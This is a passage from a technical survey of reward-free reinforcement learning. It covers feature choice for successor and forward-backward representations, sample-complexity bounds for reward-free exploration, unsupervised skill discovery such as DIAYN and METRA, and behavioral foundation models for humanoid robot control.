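If an agent can't keep every feature, it needs some way to decide which ones matter most. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, looked for the features that give the best average performance on random tasks. He considered three kinds of task:

- a random reward for every state-action pair, drawn independently from a bell curve;
- a single goal, drawn at random from the data;
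- a random number of scattered rewards, with random sizes and signs.

The same features were best for all three. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the average choice of a reference policy in the same state. The best features are the reward patterns that create the largest advantages relative to their size, because these matter most to the agent's choices.

We can apply this rule to rewards on the squares of the corridor, with random movement as the reference policy and γ = 0.9. The average squared advantage, divided by the average squared reward, is 0 for the constant pattern, about 2.0 for the left-right difference and about 0.29 for the difference between the ends and the middle. An agent with room for two features should therefore drop the constant, which the most accurate approximation of the visits kept. Touati and Ollivier describe an extension of FB that partly does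 this by separately storing the part of the visit prediction that doesn't depend on the action, so that F and B only have to represent differences between actions.

Researchers had often used other features, called Laplacian eigenfunctions. The Laplacian of a reference policy is Δ = I − γP, the inverse of the policy's successor representation. An eigenfunction of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. Researchers usually choose the eigenfunctions that Δ + Δ* stretches least, where Δ* is the Laplacian of the same process run backward in time. These patterns change little from one step to the next. In the corridor, they are the three patterns above, in the same order.

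Ollivier finds that if transitions are deterministic and γ is close to 1, the best features are instead the eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)* with the largest eigenvalues. The two sets of features agree if every transition is as likely as its reverse, but generally not otherwise. Driving a car breaks this condition, because the car's state includes its speed and no single action can undo a step of motion. FB's features are not exactly the best ones either, but FB and Laplacian eigenfunctions come closest among the methods that an earlier study compared, which may explain why they performed best there.

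The best features also depend on the discount factor γ, which sets how far ahead the agent looks. They capture broad differences across the world when γ is near 1, and sharp local differences when γ is near 0, where only which action in the current state gives the most immediate reward matters.

Ollivier also shows that a designer can't find good features by trying many sets and keeping the one whose values best satisfy the Bellman equation on random tasks. For the first two kinds of task, the average squared error in that equation equals the number of state-action pairs minus the number of independent features, whichever features the designer picks. In the lamp room, any four independent features would give an error of 8.

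These results assume that the agent stays close to the reference policy. Ollivier adds a penalty for departing from it and studies the case where the penalty is large, so the agent makes roughly one small improvement to the reference policy. The assumption is reasonable for an agent limited to the information in its data, but it is unclear how well the conclusions hold for one that departs far from the reference policy. He also leaves open how an agent could learn the best features in a large world.

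### A choice of features is a guess about future tasks

Although the three kinds of random task don't favor broad patterns over fine ones, broad patterns are more useful to represent when γ is near 1 because they create larger advantages. A designer who expects particular tasks should weigh the patterns differently. If the corridor has room for only one feature, the left-right difference is better when both kinds of task are equally common. The ends-middle difference becomes better when its tasks are more than about seven times as common (2.0/0.29 ≈ 7). Any set of features that cannot express every reward therefore acts as a prior over tasks, which is an assumption made before any task arrives about which tasks are likely or important.

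FB makes such assumptions even though it receives no reward during training. It trains on random values of z, each of which represents some reward, which is why Di Ventura and colleagues call its training "pseudo reward-free". Ollivier's task models also depend on the data, since they place goals and scattered rewards where the recorded agent has been. A preference for broad patterns can also conflict with what people want. Someone who asks a robot to put a glass on a table cares about a centimeter's difference near the edge, because it can determine whether the glass falls.

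Designers who know that rewards will depend only on certain variables can also make that assumption explicit by training B on those variables alone. Touati and Ollivier did this in Ms. Pac-Man, where B received only the character's position on the screen. The agent could then pursue any reward that depended on that position, but not one that depended on the monsters' positions. F still received the whole screen, because the monsters affect where the character can safely go.

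### Describing tasks in stages

In plain FB, z is a linear function of the reward, because the agent always averages the reward against the same d features. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2025) makes the later features depend on the earlier results. The agent first computes a coarse block z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)], then uses it to compute z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s,z₁)], and so on for further blocks.

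Suppose a building has ten rooms and describing a position within a room takes five features. Plain FB might need 50 features to describe a goal precisely in any room. An auto-regressive agent can use the first block to identify the room and then reuse the same five features for the position inside it. The meaning of those five features depends on the room.

Cetin and colleagues prove that the policy is still optimal if the two FB conditions hold exactly with the new B. They also prove that two blocks are enough to represent any rule, linear or nonlinear, for turning rewards into task vectors. The agent still describes each task with only d numbers, and the method has its own prior, which favors tasks that can be described in stages from coarse to fine.

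The practical gains were modest. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach precise positions, a better method of learning policies from recorded data had already more than doubled the score, and the new features then raised it by about 15 percent. In tests with simulated walking robots, the features helped slightly or not at all. Cetin and colleagues suggest that limited exploration in the data or the simplicity of the environments may explain this, and that the expressive power of the task vector was not the main limit there.

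### Searching among possible behaviors

Another approach is to represent every possible behavior without tying each one to a reward. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, start from the fact that visits have to balance. The visits to a state must equal the visits from starting there plus the discounted visits that flow in from other states. This gives a set of linear equations, and every solution has the form

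M = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + b,

where the patterns φ and the offset b depend only on the world's transitions. A policy determines only the weights w.

In the room without the lamp, suppose the robot starts on the left and can stay or cross at each step. Scale the discounted visits so that they sum to 1, and let w₁ be the share spent staying on the left and w₂ the share spent staying on the right. With γ = 0.9, the balance equations fix the other two shares:

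- crossing from the left: (1 − w₁ − 0.9w₂)/1.9;
- crossing from the right: (0.9 − 0.9w₁ − w₂)/1.9.

No share can be negative, so the possible behaviors form a triangle of points (w₁, w₂). Its corners are (1, 0), where the robot always stays on the left; (0, 0), where it crosses at every step; and (0, 0.9), where it crosses once and then stays on the right. For a reward of 1 on the right, the third corner is best. The robot spends 0.9 of its discounted time on the right, which gives a total value of 9.

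When given a reward function, the agent searches for the weights that yield the most reward while keeping all visits nonnegative. It doesn't have to compress the reward function into a task vector first. Training also avoids FB's circular dependency, because the agent learns the patterns from fixed, randomly generated policies. With 128 dimensions, its average score was 7 to 20 percent higher than FB's in each of four simulated domains.

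The method also has limitations. In large worlds, the agent can only approximately enforce the rule that visits are nonnegative. For the four simulated domains, Agarwal and colleagues split each pattern into a part for the current state and action and a part for the future state, which limits what the patterns can represent. They also leave open how many patterns an agent needs. Di Ventura and colleagues add that the search makes the method a borderline case of zero-shot learning, although it only selects among behaviors the agent has already represented.

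### Objectives that no reward describes

The methods so far all assume that the task is to maximize a reward added up over time. Some goals can't be expressed this way. Imagine a world with one state and two actions, and an agent that should use both actions equally often. No reward makes this the only optimal behavior. If the reward is higher for one action, the best policy is to take that action every time. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including those that always take the same action.

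*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends FB to goals that depend on the whole pattern of visits, such as exploring evenly, imitating someone who acts partly at random, or earning reward while respecting a limit. Plain FB may learn only policies that always take the same action in a given state. Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness during training, and the length of z controls the size of the bonus. A zero vector makes all actions equally likely, and longer vectors make the policy less random.

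Bagatella and colleagues prove that if training is exact, then for any smooth objective on visits, some z gives a policy arbitrarily close to optimal. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that z. In a small test world, the agent tried 1,024 random vectors, predicted the visits each would produce, and chose the one that scored best. When both methods used a separate generative model to predict the visits, soft FB averaged 0.89 over seven kinds of objective and plain FB averaged 0.68. They scored the same on ordinary rewards, but when the objective was to explore evenly, soft FB scored 0.90 and plain FB 0.37. Without the generative model, soft FB's exploration score fell to 0.49, because its own F and B did not predict the visits accurately enough to guide the search.

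## Reward-free exploration

The methods described so far learn from a record of transitions and mostly don't address how to collect it. The guarantee for forward-backward representations, for example, assumes that the data cover every state the agent can reach. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies how an agent can collect such a record before it knows the reward, and how much experience this takes.

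### Two phases

In the exploration phase, the agent acts for K episodes of H steps each. It can choose a new policy for each episode, and it observes states but no rewards. In the planning phase, the agent receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the data it collected, without acting again. It may have to do this for any number of reward functions, including ones chosen to exploit weaknesses in the data.

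Each step gives an undiscounted reward between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than H in an H-step episode. A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward from the start of an episode is within ε of the best possible. An exploration method is judged by how many episodes it needs before it can, with high probability, supply ε-optimal policies for all reward functions.

Exploring at random can be very slow. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, one action takes the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random will get through all 20 steps in about one episode in a million.

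### The algorithm

Jin and colleagues have the agent practice reaching each state in turn:

1. For each state s and step h, the agent makes up a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. It trains on this reward with a standard algorithm and keeps all the policies it used along the way.
2. It changes these policies so that they choose an action at random when they reach s at step h. This way it will try every action there.
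3. It pools the policies for all states and steps. In each further episode it draws one policy from the pool, follows it and records what happens.
4. When a reward arrives, the agent estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If action a led from s to s′ in 30 out of 100 recorded cases, the estimate is 0.3. It then plans in this estimated model with any standard planner.

Some states are almost unreachable whatever the agent does. A state is δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. The algorithm sets δ = ε/(2|S|H²), where |S| is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. With 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, δ is five in a million. The agent doesn't need to learn anything about states below this threshold. At any given step, its chance of being in one of them is at most |S|δ, and a mistake there loses at most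 H in reward. The total loss over H steps is therefore at most H²|S|δ, which is ε/2.

Jin and colleagues prove that no policy takes an action in a significant state more than 2|S||A|H times as often as that action appears there in the recorded data, where |A| is the number of actions. The factor of 2 arises because the practice policies reach their target, on average, at least half as often as the best policy would. The |A| comes from choosing actions at random, and |S|H is the number of targets that share the pool.

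### Why rare states need fewer visits

This guarantee allows fewer visits to states that are harder to reach. Suppose a robot can always get to the kitchen, but no policy gets it to the attic more than once in a hundred episodes. Its record contains 10,000 visits to the kitchen and 100 to the attic. Estimation error is roughly one over the square root of the number of visits, so it is about 0.01 for the kitchen and 0.1 for the attic.

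An error about the attic affects a policy's predicted value only when the policy goes there, which is at most 1 percent of the time. The attic therefore adds about 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the prediction error, while the kitchen adds about 0.01. Waiting for 10,000 visits to the attic would take a hundred times as many episodes and hardly improve the prediction.

With enough data, the estimated model gives every policy a value within ε of its true value, under every reward. At worst, the model overestimates the value of the policy the planner picks by ε and underestimates the value of the best policy by ε, so the chosen policy's true value is below the best policy's by at most 2ε plus any error made by the planner.

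### How many episodes it takes

The number of episodes in the algorithm's guarantee has a leading term of order |S|²|A|H⁵/ε², meaning that constants and logarithms are left out. A second term, |S|⁴|A|H⁷/ε, matters less as ε shrinks. Jin and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least order |S|²|A|H²/ε² episodes in some worlds. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about four times as much exploration, as does doubling the number of states. When the reward is known in advance, the number of episodes grows only in proportion to |S|.

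Later work narrowed the gap in the dependence on H. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) replaced the separate practice targets with a single measure of uncertainty. For each state, action and step, the agent computes an upper bound on how wrong its value estimates could be under any policy and any reward. The bound combines the uncertainty about the next transition with the largest bound the agent might face afterwards, so it behaves like a value function with uncertainty in place of reward. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest bound, and it stops exploring once the bound at the initial state falls below ε/2. This lowered the leading term to |S|²|A|H⁴/ε², and Ménard and colleagues then reached |S|²|A|H³/ε² with a different exploration bonus.

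### A limited number of rewards

A designer may have only a few hundred rewards in mind, even if the agent doesn't know them while it explores. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They call it reward-agnostic exploration, a narrower use of "reward-agnostic" than the general one used so far. The number of rewards must be at most polynomial in |S|, |A| and H, and the rewards can't depend on the agent's data. In reward-free exploration, by contrast, the data must serve every possible reward.

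Their agent looks for a mixture of policies that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of its visit probabilities over all states, actions and steps. The logarithm heavily penalizes neglecting any of them. Suppose the agent only chooses between two rooms. The best mixture visits each half the time. A policy that always goes left visits the left room 1/0.5 = 2 times as often as the mixture does and never visits the right room, so the ratios are 2 and 0, which add up to 2, the number of rooms. In general, the ratios for any policy add up to at most |S||A|H, the number of combinations of state, action and step. This guarantee is tighter than the one from practicing each state separately, which limits each ratio separately rather than their sum.

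When the agent receives the rewards, it plans cautiously by subtracting a penalty from the value of actions it has little data on. Li and colleagues prove that order |S||A|H³/ε² episodes are enough if ε is small. No method can do better in the worst case, even for one known reward, so withholding a modest number of rewards during exploration requires almost no extra episodes.

The condition on ε turned out to be severe. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, gave the earlier method's second term as |S|⁴|A|⁴H⁶/ε. With 100 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, that term is the larger of the two unless ε is below a billionth. It is so large because the method restarts a learning algorithm in each round of its search for a mixture. Ridel and Cohen use one continuous run instead. The agent gets a made-up reward of 1/(c + N) for each action in each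 state at each step, where N counts how often it has already done this and c is a constant. The reward fades as the agent becomes familiar with a place. Their bound for a limited set of rewards is of order

|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε.

The leading term is the same as in Li and colleagues' earlier result, and the improvement is in the second term. They also prove that reward-free exploration needs at least order |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes when transition probabilities can differ from step to step. This confirms a conjecture by Li and colleagues and shows that Ménard's method is essentially optimal.

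With 100 states, the leading terms for the two problems differ by a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the new bound guarantees the full saving only when ε is below about 1/(|S|H), or 0.001 for episodes of 10 steps. At ε = 0.1, the bound's second term is 100 times the first, which makes it as large as the requirement for all rewards. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge a gap between the best known upper and lower bounds when ε is large.

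### Where the extra factor of |S| comes from

In a simple example, an action leads to one of 100 rooms with equal probability. The agent has tried it 10,000 times and estimated each room's probability by counting. If someone had chosen 50 rooms to reward before the agent began, its estimate of the chance of a reward would typically be off by about 0.005.

Suppose the reward goes to exactly those rooms that came up more often than their true probabilities predict. Each estimate is off by only about 0.0008 on average, but the errors all point the same way and add up to about 0.04. A guarantee for every reward has to cover this case, so the agent needs about 64 times as many tries to bring the total error down to 0.005, and that multiple grows in proportion to the number of rooms.

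If the reward functions are fixed in advance, the number of tries needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of reward functions. With 100 rooms, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose which rooms to reward, and the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is about 69. Preparing for every choice at once therefore brings back a factor proportional to the number of rooms.

Jin and colleagues build their lower bound from the same problem. Their hard example is a branching tree that the agent already knows. At the bottom are about |S| states, where every action leads to one of about |S| end states with nearly equal probabilities, and the agent doesn't know the small differences between them. To maximize a single reward, it needs to estimate only a few averages, but to serve all rewards it must learn roughly |S| × |S| × |A| probabilities. Ridel and Cohen let the agent wait at the top of the tree and make the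 final probabilities depend on when it sets off. The agent then has to learn on the order of H versions of the same world, which adds the missing factor of H to the bound.

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) attributes the factor instead to the need to cover |S| possible target states. This explanation is less convincing, because an agent with a limited list of rewards also has to reach all of those states but doesn't need the extra data. The survey also puts the break-even point at about |S| tasks, below which learning each task from scratch takes less data. That comparison leaves out reward-agnostic exploration. If the tasks are fixed in advance and ε is small enough, collecting one shared record takes little more data than learning a single task, so sharing can save data from the second task on.

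### What this says about world structure

All the algorithms described in detail above estimate transition probabilities and plan with them. They do this because, as Li and colleagues explain, an accurate estimate of the transitions is enough to find a reliable policy for any reward. An agent that does this learns task-independent facts about its world, except for places it can hardly ever reach.

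An agent that needs many episodes to learn doesn't necessarily have to keep a model afterwards. A robot might need a million episodes to find out which of two levers gives slightly more reward, then store the answer in one bit. Similarly, an agent with a fixed list of rewards could compute a policy for each and discard the rest. An earlier algorithm for a limited list, by Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), is model-free.

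The case for a model is stronger when the agent must serve every reward. To prove their lower bound, Jin and colleagues show how to recover the transition probabilities from the agent's policies. They start with a large set of candidate distributions for each action, one of which is true, and construct a family of rewards for each candidate. A near-optimal agent will choose that action more than half the time under every reward in the family if and only if the candidate is the true one. Someone who asks for enough policies can therefore identify the true candidate.

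In these specially built worlds, the information must be somewhere in the agent, although it could be stored as a raw recording rather than a table of probabilities. The argument applies only to such worlds, and only if the person reading the policies knows the candidates beforehand. It leaves open whether something similar holds for agents in general.

### Larger state spaces

A camera can produce more images than an agent could ever visit, so a cost that grows with |S|² is prohibitive. The usual way out is to assume that the transitions have a simpler structure. In a linear Markov decision process, each transition probability has the form

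P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)μ_d(s′),

where the agent knows the d features φ but not the functions μ.

Suppose a boat crosses a lake with three currents. Each action in each place puts the boat into one of the currents with known probabilities, and each current carries it to a range of places that the agent has yet to discover. Three probabilities describe any action in any place, however many places the lake has, so the feature dimension d is 3. When the boat enters a current, the agent learns something about every other action that might lead into it. The agent can therefore explore by trying actions whose features its data don't yet cover well, without having to visit every place.

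The definition also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the features, so "any reward" means any reward of that form, as it did for successor features. A reward for where the boat ends up has this form, but a reward for where it set out from generally doesn't.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, an algorithm by Ruosong Wang and colleagues needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes in this setting, where d is the number of features. For a world with a million states and 20 features, d³ is 8,000 while |S|² is a trillion. But the bound is poor if there are many features. An ordinary table amounts to one feature per state-action pair, so d = |S||A| and the number of episodes grows with |S|³, which is worse than for the original algorithm.

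On the lake, three dimensions are enough to describe all visits after the present one, because those visits depend on which current the boat enters first. This is consistent with the proof that an exact forward-backward representation needs a dimension for every state-action pair, because the proof also counts the visit the agent is making now, which is different for every pair.

It is hard to know whether the assumption holds. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* suggests a check for CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The designer records some random behavior, fits a linear model to five candidate features (the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle and angular velocity, and whether the agent pushes right), and measures the model's errors on new data. If the errors are large when the pole is nearly horizontal, where its motion is far from linear, the five features are not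 enough.

Low-rank models use the same formula, but the features need not be known in advance. The boat's agent would see only its location and have to discover the currents. The amount of exploration needed can still depend on d instead of |S|, but the guarantees require that d is small and that the right features are among the candidates the agent considers. In the block model, a special case, every image comes from exactly one of a few hidden states. A designer can look for low-rank structure by encoding recorded transitions as vectors and checking whether a few directions account for most of the variation. If they don't, these guarantees probably don't apply.

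### From guarantees to practice

For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1 (1 percent of the largest possible total reward), |S|²|A|H³/ε² is 4 billion episodes, before constants and logarithms. That is far too many for a robot, even in an environment this small.

The bounds are high partly because they describe the worst possible world. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, 2023) gives an algorithm for which the number of episodes depends on the particular world and can fall below the worst-case figure where exploring is easy. The bounds also allow the transition probabilities to change at every step, which makes the problem harder than many real ones. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) keeps them constant and caps the total reward at 1. The number of episodes needed is then of order |S|²|A|/ε² and grows only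 logarithmically with H. For the same world and the same 1 percent accuracy, that is 400 million episodes.

*The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) shows that a polynomial number of agents exploring in parallel can learn the transitions in only H rounds, though together they still need a great deal of experience.

Other assumptions are harder to relax. The algorithms assume that the agent returns to a starting state after every episode, but a robot that falls down the stairs may need someone to carry it back up. They also treat every reachable state as worth visiting, even one the agent can't leave without help, because some reward might depend on it. Finally, they rely on subroutines that find the best-fitting function. For linear models, these subroutines are reliable and take little compute, but *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes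 that training a neural network offers no such worst-case guarantee.

Deep learning agents usually explore with simpler signals, such as curiosity about surprising transitions or the entropy of their state visits, which measures how evenly the visits are spread. Visits close enough to maximum entropy cover every state of a finite world well enough to plan for any reward. However, Jin and colleagues calculated that reaching this coverage with an entropy algorithm by Elad Hazan and colleagues takes a number of episodes that grows with |S|⁵ instead of |S|², although a sharper analysis might lower that figure.

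## Unsupervised pretraining for control

In unsupervised pretraining, researchers train agents with simple objectives that need no task reward, and judge the results by experiment rather than by worst-case guarantees. The agent interacts with its environment or learns from recorded data, and acquires some combination of stored experience, a transition model and a set of policies. When given a task, it either continues training or immediately picks a policy.

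### Curiosity and entropy

In the simplest form of curiosity, a network predicts the next state, and the agent's reward is the squared error of the prediction. The reward shrinks wherever the network has learned to predict what happens, which pushes the agent toward places where the predictions are still poor.

Such an agent can get stuck watching random events. Suppose the robot in the room can see the television only from the left, and the channel switches with probability 0.1 at each step. The best possible prediction of whether it will switch is 0.1, and the average squared error of that prediction is 0.09 however long the network trains. The robot can therefore earn a small reward forever by staying on the left. One remedy is to train several networks and reward the agent when their predictions disagree, so that the reward disappears once they all predict 0.1.

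With an entropy objective, the agent maximizes the following quantity, where ρ(s) is the share of time it spends in state s:

H(ρ) = −Σ ρ(s) log ρ(s).

In the lamp room, always staying in one state gives an entropy of 0, and visiting all four equally often gives log 4, or about 1.39. When states are continuous, a common substitute is to reward the agent for being far from the nearest states it has visited.

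In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) argue that both kinds of method break down when the agent has a complicated body. The state of a simulated four-legged "ant", for example, consists of 29 numbers, and its joints can take endless combinations of angles, so an agent can keep finding new poses without leaving its starting point. In their experiments, pure exploration methods mostly produced chaotic movement and did not fully explore the ant's surroundings.

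### Learning skills

In skill discovery, the agent learns many policies at once. A single network takes the state and a skill vector z, and each z should produce a different behavior. A well-known method, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018, maximizes the mutual information between skills and states,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S),

which measures how much an observer learns about the skill by seeing one state. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q(z|s) that the agent is using skill z, given that it is in state s. The agent's reward is log q(z|s) − log p(z), where p(z) is how often it uses the skill. It also gets a bonus for varied actions.

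This objective does not measure how different the skills are. Suppose a robot in a long corridor has two equally common skills, one that moves it a centimeter to the left and one a centimeter to the right. If the discriminator can tell them apart with certainty, the reward is already at its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, and skills that moved the robot ten meters in each direction would earn no more.

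METRA replaces distinguishability with distance. It learns a map φ from states to a small space, and maximizes the expected value of

Σ (φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t))·z, subject to ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1 for any two states one step apart.

The sum equals (φ(last state) − φ(first state))·z, so the agent earns more the farther it travels in the direction z. The constraint stops φ from inflating distances. In the corridor, φ can be the robot's position in steps. With z = 1, a robot that walks ten steps to the right earns 10, and one that stops after one step earns 1. Because φ measures distance in time steps, not pixels, the method also works with camera images. To reach a goal g from state s, the agent uses the direction of φ(g) − φ(s) as its skill.

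Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. Only METRA discovered varied ways of moving around for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that learned from images. The floor was colored so that the images showed the robot's position. When a second controller learned to choose among the skills for five new tasks, METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on most of them. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) adapts METRA's objective to symmetrical behaviors.

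METRA gets these results by representing only part of the state. A two-dimensional φ for the ant captures running in every direction but not every leg pose, because it takes longest to travel between places that are far apart. There may then be no suitable skill for a later task that depends on the position of one leg. φ can also shrink distances that matter. If dropping off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes fifty, φ must still put the top and bottom within distance 1 of each other.

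### The geometry of reachable behavior

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) show in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that methods like DIAYN cannot, in general, learn enough skills to have one for every task.

A policy can be described by its discounted state distribution, the share of discounted time it spends in each state. The reachable distributions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. The polytope is convex because any weighted average of two reachable distributions is also reachable. A policy's return is a linear function of its shares, so every reward on states has an optimal policy at a corner, or vertex, of the polytope. Conversely, every vertex is optimal for some reward.

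Mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each skill's state distribution and the average distribution over all skills. This divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. An agent that maximizes mutual information uses only the skills farthest from the average, which always lie at vertices, so it can skip vertices that are closer.

Suppose a robot chooses one of three doors and stays in whichever room it reaches:

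- door 1 leads to room A with probability 0.9 and to room C with probability 0.1;
- door 2 leads to room B with probability 0.9 and to room C with probability 0.1;
- door 3 leads to A or B with probability 0.4 each and to C with probability 0.2.

If the agent uses doors 1 and 2 equally often, its average distribution is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The divergence from this average is about 0.62 for each of those doors but only 0.04 for door 3. Using door 3 would lower the mutual information, so the agent never learns it as a skill. Yet door 3 is a vertex, and it is the best choice when the reward is in room C because it doubles the robot's chance of success.

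Eysenbach and colleagues also show that a world with |S| states allows at most |S| different skills, unless the vertices happen to line up in a special way. All the skills in use must be equally far from the average distribution, so each skill adds an equation. There are only |S| unknowns to satisfy these equations, because the average distribution has |S| − 1 free numbers and the common distance adds one more. The polytope can have as many as |A|^|S| vertices, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 states and 2 actions, that means at most 10 skills for up to 1,024 vertices. A longer skill vector only produces duplicates. Training a policy to reach each state in turn doesn't find every vertex either.

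An agent that chooses one skill from such a collection therefore can't serve all tasks. A planner or a forward-backward (FB) representation might still do so, because it can work out a policy from the reward without storing one for each vertex. The skills can also be a good starting point for further learning. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the skills' average state distribution is the best place to start when an opponent picks the reward and the agent is penalized for moving away from its starting distribution. But the proof assumes that the agent can adjust its state distribution directly. A real agent can only adjust its policy's parameters, and has to explore to find out how that changes the states it visits.

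### Benchmarks

The Unsupervised RL Benchmark, which Michael Laskin and colleagues released in 2021, tested whether pretraining speeds up later learning. Agents controlled a simulated walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm for up to two million steps without a task reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn each of 12 tasks. None of the eight methods tested solved the benchmark.

In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), Ahmed Touati, Jérémy Rapin and Yann Ollivier removed the second stage of learning. Their agents trained on existing data, which separated the quality of the representation from the quality of exploration, and then had to act immediately on each new reward. With a good dataset, forward-backward (FB) representations reached 85 percent of the performance of agents trained on the task's reward. Successor features did well with Laplacian eigenfunctions, but several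 other features gave inconsistent results.

Researchers now often call such agents behavioral foundation models. Each is a family of policies trained without task rewards that responds to a prompt, such as a reward, a goal or a recorded motion. Recent work has found weaknesses at several stages, from learning the features to choosing a policy.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler way to learn features. A network encodes a state as a set of features, then uses the actions that follow to predict the features of the next several states. Standard safeguards kept the network from giving every state the same features, but the features still grew more alike during training. If every state has nearly the same features, any reward built from them is nearly constant, so they can represent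 few useful tasks. A penalty on correlated features, similar to the one in FB, solved the problem. The resulting features matched or beat those from more complicated methods, and still worked on recordings with poor coverage where the other methods did badly. The agent still has to learn successor features and policies on top of them.

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) changes how practice tasks are chosen. Most methods draw the task vector z at random from all directions. Suppose an agent's possible behaviors differ along only two directions in feature space, with a variance of 1 in each. The returns of different policies on a random task then have an average variance of 1 with two features, but only 2/100 = 0.02 with 100 features, because most random directions have little to do with anything the agent can change. Differences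 this small are hard to detect amid training noise. The paper instead takes task vectors from stretches of recorded behavior, which raised zero-shot performance by an average of 20 percent. The gain comes from favoring tasks that resemble what the data already contain.

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) found that four pretrained models contained better policies for a given reward than the ones the models selected. The researchers left the networks unchanged and searched for a better z by trial and error, which meant adjusting hundreds of numbers instead of the millions involved in retraining the policy. Across 64 tasks in five domains, this improved performance by 10 to 40 percent within a few tens of episodes. In one case, a simulated humanoid raised its return from 48 to 247 in ten episodes. The improved agent is no longer zero-shot,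 since it has practiced the task.

Both the standard method and this search start from a set of states labeled with their rewards. A person who gives feedback only while watching the robot can't supply such a set. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) has the agent discover the reward by acting. The agent repeatedly tries policies from its pretrained family, favoring those that look promising or would reduce its uncertainty about the reward. So far this has been tested only in one simple environment.

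### Controlling a humanoid

Humanoids are a hard test for unsupervised pretraining because most actions make them fall over. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) explain that unsupervised exploration therefore rarely produces useful experience. When the representation has limited dimensions and the data is poor, plain forward-backward (FB) learning tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about.

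Their method, FB-CPR, steers FB toward recordings of human movement. The recordings show a sequence of body positions without the muscle forces or motor commands that produced them, and carry no rewards or labels. Training works as follows:

1. The agent turns each recorded clip into a task vector by averaging B(s), FB's backward vector, over the states in the clip.
2. A discriminator learns to tell whether a pair (s, z) comes from a clip or from the agent's own behavior. Its output D(s,z) is the estimated probability that the pair comes from a clip.
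3. The agent receives a style reward of log(D/(1 − D)). This is 0 when the discriminator can't tell, and about 2.2 when D is 0.9.
4. The policy maximizes F(s,a,z)·z + αQ(s,a,z), where F·z is FB's usual estimate of the task value, Q is the expected total style reward, and α sets how much style matters.

The discriminator must take z as input as well as the state. Suppose half the clips show walking and half show dancing. If every policy walked half the time and danced half the time, the agent would visit the right states overall, but no policy would reproduce a clip.

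During training, the agent practices with task vectors drawn from clips, states it has reached and random directions. The resulting model, Meta Motivo, controls a simulated humanoid with 23 movable body parts. A user can prompt it with a motion to follow, a pose to reach or a reward to maximize. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that the model was competitive with methods trained for specific tasks and better than the other unsupervised methods they tried.

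In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) moved this approach to a real robot, the Unitree G1, which has 29 controllable joints. They trained the policy in simulation with 40 human motion recordings, each several minutes long, adapted to the robot's body. They also randomly varied masses, friction and other physical properties so that the policy wouldn't depend on one simulation. The policy uses only what the real robot can sense, including a short history of joint movements and its own actions. The networks that evaluate the policy during training also receive the full simulated state.

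A single pretrained model then controlled the real robot in response to three kinds of prompt:

- Given motions, it followed walking styles, energetic dances, fighting and sports moves, including some reconstructed from ordinary video.
- Given poses, it moved smoothly from one to the next, and came close even when a pose was physically impossible.
- Given rewards, it walked at set speeds, sat, crouched and raised its arms. Adding two rewards made it walk backward with its arms up.

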